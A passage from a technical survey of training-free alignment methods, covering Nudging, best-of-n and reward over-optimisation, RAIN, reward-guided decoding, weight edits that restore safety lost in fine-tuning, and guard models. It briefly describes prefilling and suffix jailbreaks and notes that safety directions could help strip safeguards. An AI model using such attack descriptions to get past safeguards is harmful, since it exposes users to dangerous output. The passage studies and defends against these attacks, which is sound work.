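*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) needed only one small model. It builds on Lin and colleagues' finding that base and tuned models disagree at only a few tokens. Fei and colleagues found that these are mostly tokens where the base model's top choice has a low probability. In one of their analyses, that probability was below 50 percent at only 11 percent of positions, but those positions included over 80 percent of the important disagreements.

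In Nudging, the large base model writes until the probability of its top token falls below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4. The small aligned model then supplies one word, such as "Sure" or "Let's", and the base model continues from there. The table shows average scores over 11 tests of reasoning and knowledge:

| Large base model | Alone | Small aligned model alone | With Nudging | Developer's tuned version |
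|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo-7B | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

In most cases, the small model supplied only about 10 percent of the tokens. On Llama-2-70B, Nudging added about 15 percent to the running cost. In a smaller comparison, it scored 5 to 10 points higher than proxy-tuning. The two models don't need to share a vocabulary because Nudging passes whole words between them. Gemma-2-27B with help from the small Llama 2 chat model solved 65.3 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, while the much larger Llama-2-70B chat model solved 48.5 percent. A group could therefore keep one small aligned model and reuse it when a better base model comes out.

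The nudged models were much safer than the base models on the harmful requests that Lin and colleagues had used to test URIAL. However, the small model intervenes only when the base model is uncertain, so a base model that confidently continues a harmful answer would never trigger it. An attacker might be able to create that confidence by writing the start of the answer. Fei and colleagues also warn that someone could use a small harmful model to steer a large one toward harmful answers.

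### Generating several answers and keeping the best

Best-of-*n* selects from complete answers without changing how the model writes them. The model generates *n* answers, a reward model scores them, and the user keeps the highest-scoring one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that this uses the reward model to rank answers rather than to train the model. The method requires no training if a released reward model is used, and it also works on closed models.

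Selection can move a model only a limited distance from its original behaviour. A common measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its original probability, then average over the new answers. For best-of-*n*,

KL divergence ≤ log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

using natural logarithms. To see where this comes from, rank all possible answers by reward from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and call the rank *v*. One random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. The best of *n* answers has a probability density of *nv*<sup>*n*−1</sup>, which is highest near 1. The divergence is the average of log(*nv*<sup>*n*−1</sup>), or log *n* plus *n* − 1 times the average of log *v*. That average is −1/*n*, which gives the formula. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the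 result is an upper bound. The true divergence is smaller if some answers are common enough to appear several times among the samples. A model that always gave the same answer would not change at all.

The bound grows slowly, from 1.20 for 8 answers to 3.17 for 64. The density also never exceeds *n*, so best-of-*n* can make an answer at most *n* times as likely as before. This causes a coverage problem when acceptable answers are rare. If a fraction *p* of a model's answers are acceptable, all *n* samples fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, and even a perfect judge then has no acceptable answer to choose. With eight samples, this happens 6 percent of the time if 30 percent of answers are acceptable, but 92 percent of the time if only 1 percent are. For a 95 percent chance of at least one acceptable answer, a user needs 9 samples in the first case and 299 in the second. A successful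 jailbreak can easily create the second case by making refusals rare.

### When the reward model is wrong

Reward models sometimes give bad answers high scores. The more answers a user generates, the more likely it is that at least one of them is bad but scores highly. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and reward scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for wrong ones. Correct answers score higher on average, but wrong answers are 17 times as common among scores above 4. Best-of-*n* would choose a correct answer 59 percent of the time with three samples but only about 16 percent with 64.

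*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses best-of-*n* as this kind of contest between the highest-scoring correct and wrong answers. In some cases more samples keep helping, and in others accuracy eventually falls. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a rise followed by a fall is inevitable for a broad class of methods that includes best-of-*n*. The papers make different assumptions, so a user can't tell from theory alone which pattern to expect.

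Theory also gives an idea of how bad the loss can be. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a case in which the average true reward falls short of the best achievable by at least

0.17 × ε × √*n*

where ε measures the reward model's error. In that case, going from 16 to 64 samples doubles the guaranteed loss. This is a worst case, and the conclusion depends on how one measures success. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) gives a more favourable analysis based on win rate, or how often the selected answer beats one from a comparison model. Even there, part of the possible loss remains when the reward model is perfect, because the original model may rarely write an answer as good as the comparison model's.

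The fall also appears in experiments. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), ordinary best-of-*n* first improved on GSM8K and then got worse as the number of samples grew. In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, Lin and Zhang (2026) generated up to 48 answers per question on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Accuracy peaked and then declined while the reward kept rising.

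Several remedies make the selection less aggressive. *From Curiosity to Caution* applies pessimism, a principle from reinforcement learning that penalizes options whose value is uncertain, and accuracy kept improving with more samples. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking* proposes HedgeTune, an algorithm that finds how strongly to rely on the reward. *Tail Competition* estimates the risk of taking too many samples from the reward scores alone, which helps when the correct answers are unknown. The estimate assumes the scores separate correct answers from wrong ones, and it may be unreliable when wrong answers score higher on average.

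### A model that judges its own draft

Li, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *RAIN*, did without a reward model by having the language model evaluate its own draft. RAIN builds the answer a few tokens at a time:

1. The model samples several short continuations of the text so far.
2. It extends one of them and answers a multiple-choice question about whether the result is harmful. It does this twice, with the options in both orders, because models can favour option A or B. "Harmless" counts as +1 and "harmful" as −1.
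3. It goes back to the starting point and updates the average score of each continuation it followed, and of similar ones.
4. After enough rounds, it keeps the continuation it has explored most and repeats the process from there.

To decide what to explore next, RAIN chooses the continuation with the highest value of

average score + *c* × *p* × √*N* / (1 + *k*)

where *p* is the model's probability for that continuation, *k* is how often it has already explored it, *N* is the total for all the alternatives, and *c* is a constant, set to 2. Suppose one continuation has an average score of 0.5, a probability of 0.6 and eight visits, and another has a score of 0, a probability of 0.4 and one visit. Their totals are 0.9 and 1.2, so RAIN tries the second, which it knows less about.

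RAIN worked well on larger models, but its results on smaller ones suggest that its success depends on the model's judgement. The table below also shows results for a simpler method, in which the model wrote 500 answers and picked the one it judged best. All figures are percentages, and GPT-4 decided which answers were harmless.

| Model | Accuracy of its own judgements | Harmless, one answer | Harmless, best of 500 | Harmless, RAIN |
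|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 52 | 64.4 | 64.4 | 69.3 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 52 | 81.2 | 81.7 | 86.6 |
| LLaMA-30B | 81 | 82.2 | 88.1 | 97.0 |

Li and colleagues think that 500 samples did so little because there are too many possible texts to search at random. For the 7-billion-parameter models, poor judgement seems a better explanation. Well over half of their single answers were harmless, so most sets of 500 should have contained many harmless ones. A model that judges its answers correctly only 52 percent of the time is close to guessing and could not pick them out. The base version of LLaMA-2-70B judged its own answers correctly 98 percent of the time, so poor judgement may be less of a problem for strong models.

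RAIN took about four times as long as ordinary generation on the three largest models tested. It also reduced the success rate of jailbreaks that add a string of machine-generated text to the request, from 94 to 19 percent on Vicuna-33B but only from 86 to 72 percent on Vicuna-7B. These attacks were not designed to get around RAIN, so the figures are weak evidence of how well it would work against an attacker who knows that the model is checking itself.

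### Scoring each token

Best-of-*n* can reject a bad answer only after the model has finished writing it. Reward-guided decoding scores the most likely next tokens while the model writes:

new probability ∝ original probability × *e*<sup>β*V*</sup>

*V* estimates how good the final answer will be if the model chooses that token, and β sets how strongly this estimate changes the token's probability. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and values of −1 and 1. With β = 1, their probabilities become about 0.17 and 0.83.

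*V* is hard to estimate because most reward models learn from complete answers and may misjudge half a sentence. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ARGS, which applies an ordinary reward model to unfinished text. On Qwen3-1.7B, ARGS improved the average score for harmful requests from −6.5 to −3.5 but lowered the score for ordinary instructions from 1.8 to −9.6. A value model the researchers trained to score partial answers raised the two scores to 16.3 and 5.5. *Efficient Inference-time Control and Alignment*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, also concludes that stable reward-guided decoding requires a carefully designed token-level reward model.

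The best versions are therefore not strictly training-free. In *LLMdoctor*, another example, Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026) prompted a model to be helpful and then unhelpful, and measured which tokens in existing answers changed most in probability. They used these differences to train a small "doctor" model, and combined its predictions with those of a large frozen model. A 7-billion-parameter doctor guiding a 70-billion-parameter model won 82.5 percent of comparisons with a fixed smaller model, while the large model tuned with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference tuning, won 82.0 percent. In a separate test on 7-billion-parameter models, ARGS won only about a quarter of its direct comparisons with DPO.

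### Intervening only at uncertain tokens

Scoring candidates at every token is slow and can damage the text. Hu and colleagues' main proposal, sparse junction steering, uses the value model only where the language model is uncertain. They measure uncertainty by entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

where the sum covers all possible next tokens. Entropy is zero when one token is certain, 0.69 when two are equally likely and 1.39 when four are. A threshold of about 1.0 worked best across most models and tasks. Choosing tokens at random worked worse, so the benefit did not come simply from intervening less.

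Steering about 20 percent of the tokens usually matched best-of-8 with roughly a quarter of the extra computation. Steering 20 to 80 percent gave the best results, and steering more either didn't help or made the answers worse. At 20 to 40 percent, the Qwen3 base models equalled or beat their developer's instruct versions on most tests. The Llama 3 base models matched their developer's instruct versions on safety but not on helpfulness or honesty, apparently because the base models' text was less fluent to begin with.

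These comparisons mostly rely on scores from a reward model in the same Skywork series as the one that supplied the training signal, so the two may share some errors. A check with GPT-4o in some settings showed the same relative trends. The method also requires training a value model, usually as large as the language model, although a 4-billion-parameter value model could guide language models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a token can matter for safety even when the model is certain about it.

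Sparse steering reduces the computation needed for reward-guided decoding, but it still chooses among tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. Lin and Zhang's method, gradient-guided reward optimisation, tries to overcome that limit. Like sparse steering, it intervenes only at uncertain tokens. It calculates the gradient of a released reward model's score with respect to the tokens in the draft, inserts the token that should raise the score most, and lets the language model continue. It tries several insertions, usually fewer than ten, and keeps the segment with the highest reward. The method doesn't train any model, but it isn't strictly training-free because it computes gradients through the reward model for every answer.

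The researchers tested it against a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer to a harmful request. This is a hard case for best-of-*n*, since few continuations will then turn into refusals. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B in percent:

| | Harmful requests answered | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | MMLU-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 54.0 | 6.0 | 44.1 |
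| Best-of-64 | 34.3 | 0.4 | 52.5 |
| Gradient-guided | 26.2 | 3.6 | 54.0 |

The model answered 38 percent of the harmful requests when the researchers sampled several segments without the gradient, compared with 26 percent when they used it. The gradient therefore seems to have led to continuations that sampling rarely produced. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro also kept rising as the method used more computation, perhaps because comparing a few short segments makes it less likely to exploit the reward model's errors.

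Whether the method is faster than best-of-64 depends on the length of the answer. It took about a quarter longer on short replies, but only 28 percent of the time on MMLU-Pro, where the answers are much longer. It was less effective with a 3-billion-parameter language model and a weaker reward model, where the share of harmful answers fell only from 67.8 to 59.4 percent.

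## Can safety lost in fine-tuning be restored by editing weights?

A small group often fine-tunes an instruct model for its own task or downloads a copy that someone else has fine-tuned. Either way, the fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken the model's refusals. Repeating the safety training would take data and a training run for every copy. Several methods instead repair the weights by calculation, using the instruct model as a reference. They can restore much of the lost safety, but some also make the model refuse more harmless requests. A recent comparison of three of these methods relies on unreliable scoring.

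### How fine-tuning weakens refusals

In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on Alpaca, a set of about 50,000 ordinary instructions with answers. The share of harmful requests that the model answered without a refusal phrase rose from 3 percent to 87 percent. The average harmfulness of its replies, which GPT-4 rated on a scale from 1 to 5, rose only from 1.06 to 2.25, so evidently many of the replies without a refusal phrase were not very harmful.

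The size of the loss depends on the model and the training settings. Hsu and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on the same Alpaca data, with a suitable learning rate, raised the rate of harmful replies by only about 3 points. But when Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2024) also fine-tuned this model on Alpaca in *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety*, 54 percent of its replies to harmful requests received the worst possible rating.

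*SaLoRA* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation for why fine-tuning on a task unrelated to safety can still weaken safety. It assumes that harmless prompts also activate the weights that respond most to harmful ones. The gradient for the new task would then change those weights too.

### Adding back a safety vector

If fine-tuning has moved the weights away from safety, a user can try to move them back. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, do this by subtracting the weights of an unsafe model from those of a safe one and adding part of the difference to the fine-tuned model:

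safety vector = safe weights − unsafe weights

repaired weights = fine-tuned weights + γ × safety vector

The method, called RESTA, works only if the safe, unsafe and fine-tuned models share the same architecture, so that each weight has a counterpart in the others. Suppose a weight is 0.80 in the safe model and 0.60 in the unsafe one, and fine-tuning has moved it to 0.70. With γ = 0.5, the repair adds half of the 0.20 difference between the safe and unsafe models, which brings the weight back to 0.80. In a real model, the weight may have moved partly because the new task required it, and the calculation cannot separate that change from the loss of safety.

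Subtracting the base model from the chat model would capture everything that post-training added, including the ability to follow instructions. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead subtracted an unsafe version of the chat model, which they made by fine-tuning it on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers. *SafeMERGE* (2025) also needed such a run to rebuild RESTA for comparison. RESTA is therefore a borderline training-free method, because it needs one small training run per instruct model. The same vector can then repair any number of fine-tunes of that model.

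Bhardwaj and colleagues tested it on the Llama 2 chat model after fine-tuning on five kinds of data: Chinese, Hindi and English instructions, code, and mathematics. GPT-4 judged the replies to 550 harmful questions, and the table shows the average percentage it judged unsafe.

| | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| After fine-tuning | 33.6 | 22.2 |
| After fine-tuning, with RESTA | 13.2 | 4.7 |

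The 100 questions used to make the safety vector came from these same 550, which favours the method. But RESTA also worked on a separate set of questions about other topics, where it cut unsafe replies from 18.2 to 5.9 percent for models fine-tuned with LoRA and from 10.6 to 1.5 percent for fully fine-tuned models. It was less effective in Vietnamese, where two LoRA models still gave unsafe replies to 27 percent of the questions, down from 54 percent.

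The repair had little effect on task performance. The LoRA model for code dropped from 15.9 to 14.6 percent on a programming test, and the mathematics model's score did not change. These tests do not measure whether the repaired models refused more harmless requests.

### Removing an unwanted direction

Another kind of edit, called projection, removes something from the weights instead of adding to them. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024) uses it to reduce toxic language. The paper's method, ProFS, is the only method in Si and colleagues' 27 papers that edits weights. It shows clearly what a projection does and how it can go wrong, although it was not designed to repair fine-tuning.

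The edit multiplies a weight matrix *W* by a projection matrix:

new *W* = *PW*, where *P* = *I* − *VV*<sup>T</sup>

*I* is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged, and the columns of *V* are the unwanted directions, each of length one and perpendicular to the others. For example, suppose the only unwanted direction is *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and the original matrix outputs (2, −1). The dot product of the output with *v* is 0.4, so the part of the output along *v* is 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.24, 0.32). Subtracting it leaves (1.76, −1.32), whose dot product with *v* is zero. This subtraction is built into the edited matrix, so it adds no computation when the model runs.

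To find the directions, Uppaal and colleagues recorded a model's activations on 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences and subtracted one set from the other. They then used singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the variation in these differences. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the first two directions corresponded to swear words and insults, and the next two to topics such as politics. The researchers removed only the first two, from feed-forward matrices in the middle and later layers.

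The edit reduced GPT-2's toxicity score from 48.0 to 26.8, whereas DPO reduced it only to 36.4, even with 2,000 pairs. The edit also made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token) from 29.7 to 32.5.

The results depend heavily on removing the right directions. Before the decomposition, the researchers removed the average activation for non-toxic sentences from the differences, because it mostly represents common words and punctuation. When they skipped this step, toxicity fell to 9.9, but perplexity tripled to 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense, so choosing a model by toxicity score alone would have favored the broken one.

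ProFS is much less sensitive to labelling errors than DPO. Swapping the labels in a pair only reverses the sign of the difference, and the projection removes the same component whatever the sign. With half of the pairs mislabelled, ProFS's results hardly changed, whereas DPO's got worse.

### Correcting the update itself

Hsu and colleagues' method, Safe LoRA, changes the update that fine-tuning produced. For each layer, it subtracts the base model's weights from the instruct model's. The difference, *V*, shows how post-training changed that layer. Developers often release both versions, so the user needs no data and no training. The method then computes

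*C* = *VV*<sup>T</sup> / ‖*V*‖

where ‖*V*‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries in *V*. If Δ*W* is the LoRA update, *C*Δ*W* is the corrected version. Safe LoRA compares the two by cosine similarity and uses the corrected version only in layers where the similarity falls below a threshold. A low similarity means that fine-tuning moved the layer in directions unlike those of post-training.

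Suppose post-training changed one coordinate of a simplified layer by 0.3 and another by 0.1, so *V* has these two numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then ‖*V*‖ is 0.316, and *C* multiplies the first coordinate of any update by 0.28 and the second by 0.03. The correction keeps more of the update in the direction in which post-training changed the layer most, but it also shrinks the whole update. A true projection would leave the part in that direction at full size. Hsu and colleagues use this approximation because it is about 250 times faster to compute.

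The shrinking may explain one of their most striking results. After they fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples, it complied with 96 percent of harmful requests. Correcting every layer returned the rate to 3.0 percent, the same as before fine-tuning, and the MT-Bench score was 6.34, compared with 6.31 originally. One would expect these figures if the correction had simply cancelled most of the fine-tuning.

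A second experiment is more informative because the fine-tuning also taught the model something useful. The training data combined 1,000 dialogue summaries with the 100 harmful examples. Fine-tuning raised the summary score from 34 to 50.7 percent and the rate of compliance with harmful requests from 3 to 45.5 percent. Safe LoRA cut the compliance rate to 8.8 percent and lowered the summary score only slightly, to 49.8 percent, by correcting about 11 percent of the layers. Llama-3-8B needed corrections to about 35 percent of its layers. The method also works on fully fine-tuned models, because the user can get the update by subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones.

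### One direction for many models

SafetyLock, by Zhu and colleagues, applies steering directions from an instruct model to its fine-tunes. Like Inference-Time Intervention, it is a borderline method that uses probes to select attention heads and computes each head's direction as a difference of averages. In Llama-3-8B, it selects 24 heads. The user can add the directions while the model runs or store them in the weights as a bias, a fixed vector that a layer adds to its output. Finding the directions takes 2 to 10 minutes, and adding them to another fine-tune takes less than a hundredth of a second.

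In the Llama-3-8B model that had lost its safety when fine-tuned on Alpaca, SafetyLock reduced the share of replies with the worst rating from 54 percent to less than 1 percent. The model responded normally to 98.1 percent of ordinary Alpaca prompts, down from 99.4 percent. Few of these prompts resemble harmful requests, so this is a weak test of over-refusal.

In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) also take directions from the instruct model but use them differently. They ran roughly 4,000 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts through the model. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones and scaled the result to length one to get a direction *v*. This took one to two minutes on a single V100 GPU.

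They then changed the two matrices in each layer that write to the model's running sum, one in attention and one in the feed-forward network:

Δ*W* = λ*v*(*v*<sup>T</sup>*W*)

To see what this does, let *y* = *Wx* be the matrix's normal output for an input *x*. The patched matrix gives

(*W* + Δ*W*)*x* = *y* + λ(*v* · *y*)*v*

Because *v* has length one, the dot product of this new output with *v* is (1 + λ)(*v* · *y*). Han and Takahashi set λ to 0.2 for their smaller models, so the patch increases the output's component along *v* by a fifth. For example, if *v* = (0.6, 0.8), an output of (3, 4) has a dot product of 5 with *v*. The patch changes it to (3.6, 4.8), which has a dot product of 6. An output of (4, −3) is perpendicular to *v*, so the patch doesn't change it.

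Steering adds the same vector to every token, whereas this patch amplifies a distinction the model already makes. An output that points towards "harmless" also moves further in that direction, from (−3, −4) to (−3.6, −4.8). In principle, this should help limit over-refusal.

The calculation is exact for the instruct model. A fine-tuned model has slightly different matrices but receives the same stored patch, which adds a fifth of the instruct matrix's output along *v* for the same input. If that output is 5 and the fine-tuned matrix's output is 3, the patch adds 1, bringing the total to 4.

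The patch for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has only 8,192 numbers. It uses the same file format as LoRA, so standard software can attach it to a model or remove it. Safety directions can also help people weaken a model's safeguards, so Han and Takahashi plan to release theirs in stages after a misuse review.

### What public fine-tunes had lost

RESTA, Safe LoRA and SafetyLock had all been tested on models fine-tuned by the methods' own designers. Han and Takahashi instead used models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They chose well-documented ones with a range of purposes, including coding, security work and the removal of refusals, so the sample was not random.

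Each model received four scores from 0 to 100, for safety, resistance to misuse for cyberattacks, acceptance of harmless requests, and general ability. The scores combine results from 15 benchmarks, and higher is always better. The table shows how far above or below their instruct model the fine-tuned models scored on average.

| | Eight models from Llama-3.2-1B | Four models from Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
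| Safety | −4.9 | +0.7 |
| Cyber misuse | −4.8 | −2.3 |
| Harmless requests accepted | +2.6 | −20.1 |
| General ability | −9.5 | −9.2 |
| Average of the four | −4.2 | −7.7 |

Only the Llama models had become less safe on average. The Qwen models' main problem was that they refused far more harmless requests, which a safety patch would not be expected to fix.

The average for Llama also needs a correction, because one of the eight models counted as fine-tunes is the base model. It scored 15.5 points below the instruct model, which accounts for nearly half of the group's total loss. The other seven scored about 2.6 points below the instruct model on average.

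A model's description did not reliably indicate how much safety it had lost. Aegis-SFT-DPO, trained on data from a content-safety collection, had lost 14.2 points on safety, while a model whose maker had tried to remove its refusals had lost only 1.9. Either the removal had mostly failed or the benchmarks did not detect it well.

### How much the patch recovered

Han and Takahashi compared their patch with SafetyLock and RESTA on the eight Llama models:

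| | Safety | Cyber misuse | Harmless requests accepted | General ability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 16.9 | 40.2 |
| Fine-tuned, no repair | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 | 36.1 |
| SafetyLock | 56.6 | 60.7 | 16.2 | 1.1 | 33.6 |
| RESTA | 56.7 | 58.4 | 31.6 | 6.8 | 38.4 |
| Safety Direction Adapter | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 | 38.4 |

The patch recovered 2.3 of the 4.2 points lost on average, or 1.8 of 2.6 without the base model. It raised the safety score by 8.5 points, which put it above the instruct model's score. RESTA had the same overall average, but it improved safety less and led to more harmless requests being accepted. General ability was already so low that this test could hardly reveal further damage.

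SafetyLock did much worse here than in its designers' own test. Its safety gain was similar to RESTA's, but acceptance of harmless requests fell by almost half. The benchmarks here include many harmless prompts that look harmful, unlike the Alpaca prompts in the original test. Han and Takahashi also applied SafetyLock at the same strength to every model, and a weaker setting might have done less damage.

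The comparison also favours the new patch because it is the only one of the three methods that drew on the benchmarks used for testing. Han and Takahashi found its directions using about 60 percent of the prompts in each benchmark and tested it on the rest. They built the other two repairs from their designers' own data. The test prompts were new to all three methods.

Three of the eight models got worse overall with the patch. A cybersecurity model dropped 1.1 points, Vikhr (a general assistant from a Russian team) dropped 1.8, and a coding model dropped 2.0. Before the patch, the first two scored higher than the instruct model and the coding model scored only 1.2 points below it, so none of the three had much to recover. Aegis and the base model, which started furthest below the instruct model, gained more than 6 points each.

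Han and Takahashi also found that the cosine similarity between a model's refusal direction before and after fine-tuning did not predict whether the patch would help. Aegis had the lowest similarity and gained 6.5 points, while a Qwen coding model with a similarity of 0.97 gained 0.1. Similarity ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 across these eight public models, whereas Zhu and colleagues had found that safety directions stayed nearly the same after fine-tuning, which would justify reusing them.

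The results were weaker on larger models. On four fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B, the patch recovered only 0.6 of the 6.0 points lost. On four fine-tunes of Qwen3.5-27B, it raised safety by 5.6 points but lowered acceptance of harmless requests by 7.6 and general ability by 2.5, so the average fell slightly. The researchers had doubled λ to 0.4 for both groups, so the larger side effects may come from the stronger patch rather than the models' size.

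### How reliable are the scores?

Three language models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, judged every reply, and the majority decided. Most judgements were a choice between two labels, such as "refusal" and "accept". All three judges agreed on only 22.4 percent of about 276,000 replies, while three judges picking between two labels at random would agree 25 percent of the time. The judges weren't necessarily guessing, since a strict judge and a lenient one would also disagree often, leaving the third to decide the result. But the scores depend heavily on which models do the judging.

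Han and Takahashi recalculated the safety gain using each judge alone, after leaving out three models whose scores had shifted:

| Judge | Models from Llama-3.2-1B | Models from Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the three | +8.5 | +3.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +12.1 | −3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.1 | +2.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.1 | −22.0 |

By two of the three judges' scores, the patch had no effect on the safety of the Llama models. The largest judge's scores, which may well be the most accurate, showed a bigger gain than the majority's but a loss on the Qwen models. The researchers treat the figures as showing the direction of the effect rather than its exact size, but even the direction is doubtful because changing the judge can reverse it.

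Some labels were questionable. For example, the majority counted one reply as a successful attack although it began with an apology and a refusal. The researchers also had a fourth model label a sample. It agreed with the majority on 95 percent of MMLU answers and 79 percent of HarmBench replies, but on only 53 percent of replies to a cybersecurity benchmark. A small set of human labels would have helped show which judge was more reliable.

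Han and Takahashi also used fixed prompts in their tests and did not try attacks that search for wording that defeats the patched model. Zhu and colleagues tested SafetyLock against four automated jailbreak methods, whose success rates fell from 70–98 percent to 2–14 percent. Those results come from one fine-tuned model and are not evidence about the newer patch.

Han and Takahashi recommend that anyone releasing a high-stakes model test it with and without the patch, at least for safety and preferably on all four measures. Testing will usually take much longer than making the patch. A group that must test every model anyway could also consider a small training run for each one, such as brief fine-tuning on a single safety example.

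### The choice of harmless examples

Part of the over-refusal came from how Han and Takahashi had calculated *v*. They subtracted the average activation for harmless prompts, which they had taken from tests of over-refusal and general ability. They suspected that this subtraction pushed the patched models away from the behaviour they wanted to preserve on such prompts.

They therefore recalculated the direction with 2,427 ordinary Alpaca instructions as the harmless examples and left everything else the same. They tried it on Vikhr and on a Qwen model that its developer had fine-tuned on harmful data. The table shows the change in points compared with no patch.

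| | Safety | Harmless requests accepted | Average of all four measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vikhr, original examples | +0.5 | −4.8 | −1.8 |
| Vikhr, Alpaca examples | +1.1 | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen model, original examples | +4.6 | −4.2 | +0.2 |
| Qwen model, Alpaca examples | +1.6 | +4.5 | +2.8 |

With the new examples, both models accepted more harmless requests than without any patch, but the Qwen model lost about two thirds of its safety gain. Han and Takahashi picked these two models because the original patch had worked badly on them, so the results do not show that Alpaca is the better choice for every model.

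How the patch was applied mattered even more. Another version used the same direction for every layer and set λ to 1, which doubles each matrix's output along that direction. On the Qwen models, this raised the score for cyber misuse by 26.8 points and lowered acceptance of harmless requests by 21.8 points, so the models answered fewer than 5 percent of them.

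## Can a separate check or a rule for abstaining do the job?

A separate check uses the request, the answer or the model's activations to determine whether the user sees the answer. Unlike steering and weight edits, which often have side effects, it doesn't change the answering model. For safety, the best checks now catch most harmful text with little extra computation, although nearly all of them rely on training that someone else has already done. For truthfulness, a check can measure how much a model's answers vary and withhold the uncertain ones, but it will miss an error that the model makes every time.

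### A model that reviews its own answer

The simplest check sends the finished answer back to the same model. In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) put each answer into a new prompt that asked whether the text was harmful. The prompt left out the user's request, so a jailbreak in the request could not directly affect the check. They tested GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each model. The table shows the results as percentages, with the question placed before or after the text.

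| Reviewer | Author of the answers | Harmful answers caught (before / after) | Harmless answers flagged (before / after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 96 / 98 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 96 / 98 | 42 / 9 |
| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | 100 / 100 | 80 / 38 |

Llama 2 flagged far too many harmless answers when the question came first, including instructions for opening a spreadsheet. Moving the question to the end reduced these false alarms without missing more harmful answers. However, the harmful answers were fairly easy to recognise because Phute and colleagues had hand-picked explicitly harmful ones for Llama 2.

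Newer evidence on self-review is less encouraging. *CT0*, a language model for cybersecurity, missed 48.9 percent of its own refusals when its developers asked it to judge the reply it had just written. According to *CT0* (2026), a small trained classifier attached to the model was right 96.5 percent of the time and took 47 milliseconds, compared with 254 for self-review. Recognising a refusal is a different task from recognising harm, but it should be easier. Self-review also makes the user wait, since the model must finish its answer before the review can start.

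### Guard models with fixed categories

Guard models label text instead of answering it, a pattern set by Meta's Llama Guard in 2023. Llama Guard reads a prompt, and optionally the reply, and returns "safe" or "unsafe" with any categories of harm involved. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports that current guards have 1 to 9 billion parameters. They take on the order of seconds per check on an ordinary processor, so a live service needs a GPU. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports 50 to 90 milliseconds per check for guards with 7 to 9 billion parameters on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card.

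The same tests show that a guard's error rate can depend heavily on the harmless prompts used to set its threshold. The researchers set each guard's threshold to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts. Google's ShieldGemma caught 80 to 95 percent of harmful prompts when the harmless ones came from Alpaca, but only 15 to 31 percent when they came from XSTest, whose prompts resemble harmful ones. Another guard, WildGuard, caught at least 97.5 percent in every combination. The Alpaca results alone would have made the two guards look much more similar than they were.

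Fixed categories also fail when a business has its own rules. An agent that emails a document may be doing its job at one company and breaking a rule at another. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on 1,000 records of agents and users, each with a policy of 1 to 100 rules. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, which has built-in categories, found 26 percent of the violations. On DynaBench, a second test of user-written rules, it found 2 percent.

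### Guards that read a written policy

A newer kind of guard takes the policy as part of its input. Suppose a company allows staff to send customers price lists but not cost figures. If it later decides to share cost figures with one partner, someone edits the policy, and the guard applies the new rule to the next message without anyone having to collect examples or train anything.

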